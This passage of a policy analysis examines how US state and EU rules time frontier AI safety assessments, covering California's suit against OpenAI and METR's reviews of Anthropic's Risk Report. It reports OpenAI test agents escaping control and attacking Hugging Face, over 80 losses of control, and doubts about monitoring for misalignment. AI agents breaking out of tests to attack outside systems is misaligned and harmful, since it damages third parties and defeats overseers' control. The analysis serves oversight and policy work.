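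The Midas Project's answer is persuasive as a matter of good practice. If a developer waits until release day to explain how it interprets a clause, outsiders cannot contest that interpretation until people are already using the model. The same could happen with a promise to reassess a model after "significant" changes, if the developer releases an upgrade and says only in the accompanying report that it was not significant.

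The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced a case over the complaint. A group that makes a complaint has no right to a decision on it, even if the complaint is well argued.

### The lawsuit over OpenAI's tests

California's first big case against a frontier developer followed the hack of Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

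The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

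SB 53 was an awkward basis for this case because both state laws treat a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The state could still have used SB 53 if the policies OpenAI allegedly broke were part of the framework the law requires OpenAI to have, but it would first have had to establish which document is that framework.

According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI says it has published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and it objects to being singled out. The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted only the 80 or so losses of control, the maximum would be about $200,000 per defendant, so the total depends heavily on whether it counts something else, such as each person a misleading statement reached.

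The request for an injunction could matter more for timing. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, but an injunction or a settlement could require OpenAI to check its test environment before each dangerous experiment. That would set a fixed point for testing during development, which neither state's AI law does. The requirement would bind only OpenAI, and the case is at an early stage.

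In a letter of 3 August published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), fifteen state Attorneys General, none from California or New York, asked OpenAI to preserve its records. They also asked it to immediately stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" until it showed that it could run them safely. They relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy law.

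The demand is understandable after an escape from a test, but it could conflict with the EU Code. Signatories must assess a model's risk of cyber offence before releasing it, and tests of advanced hacking are among the most direct ways to do so. If OpenAI paused those tests for three months, it might have to postpone a European release until it completed the assessment.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

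Companies can also invite outsiders to check their conclusions, as Anthropic did with its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic published the report under its voluntary policy and described its models as of 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. It judged that there was a low catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend.

METR published an outside review of that conclusion on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

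How long an assessment stays valid depends on the basis for its conclusion. A conclusion based on strong safeguards might still hold for a somewhat better model, while one based on limited capabilities becomes weaker each time the developer's models improve. In the second case, the developer has to repeat the assessment as its models improve, even if its safeguards haven't changed.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An Attorney General or journalist who read only the published text would not have learned this.

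Under Anthropic's terms, the reviewers had no other internal information and gave Anthropic the right to veto or redact their review, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Still, a company with a veto could suppress a finding that it had skipped a test.

On 5 November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the risk from AI that carries out AI research. METR had better access this time. Anthropic supplied a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other internal data, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

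METR published that doubt 113 days after the date the report describes. An early warning is supposed to give a developer time to prepare, and a delay of nearly four months could use up much of that time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to the threshold among the changes since the previous report.

METR cannot order a new assessment or fine anyone, but the AI Office could cite METR's findings when asking a signatory why it considered its assessment up to date.

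Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### Changes that could alter the timing duties

In New York, section 1429 lets the new office adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the RAISE Act. The office could use this power to define what it means to describe a topic "in detail". For example, a rule could state that a framework describes internal-use assessments in detail only if it names an interval or an event that triggers them. Developers would still choose the interval or event.

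The section also allows the office to require developers to send it their frameworks. If the office asked for every amendment on the day it took effect, it would have a dated copy of each commitment. A developer could then not avoid a deadline by producing an amendment that nobody outside the company had seen.

Bill S10456, which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate on 15 May 2026, would go further by requiring the office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028 and review them every year. The standards would aim to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

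The bill does not specify how often developers must test. But the office would have to consider industry practice and other jurisdictions' laws, and the EU Code contains a six-month interval. A standard requiring every framework to contain at least that interval would end the advantage developers now gain from vague drafting. If the legislature does not pass the bill by the end of 2026, when its two-year term ends, a senator would have to reintroduce it.

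A revised EU Code could change the timing rules without an amendment to the AI Act. Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes of practice, especially as technical standards emerge. A revision could shorten the six-month interval or set a maximum time between tests during training, but it could also loosen the rules. A harmonised European standard might affect timing even more, because developers who follow one are presumed to comply with the Act, and following the Code does not give them that presumption. If the standard set easier deadlines than the Code, signatories would have good reason to switch to it.

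President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself overturn a state law, which would take an Act of Congress or a court ruling.

Several proposals for such an Act have circulated, including a leaked draft bill by Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have displaced so much state law.

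Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a different bill on 24 September 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). If a late assessment counted as a violation, the penalty could reach California's maximum after four days.

Under the RAISE Act, the New York office can let developers report critical safety incidents under an equivalent federal law instead. This option does not cover frameworks, transparency reports or internal-use summaries, so the state's timing duties would remain unless Congress displaced them. If Congress did so without imposing a similar duty to follow a published framework, a developer that missed its own test date would again face no penalty under either state's AI law.
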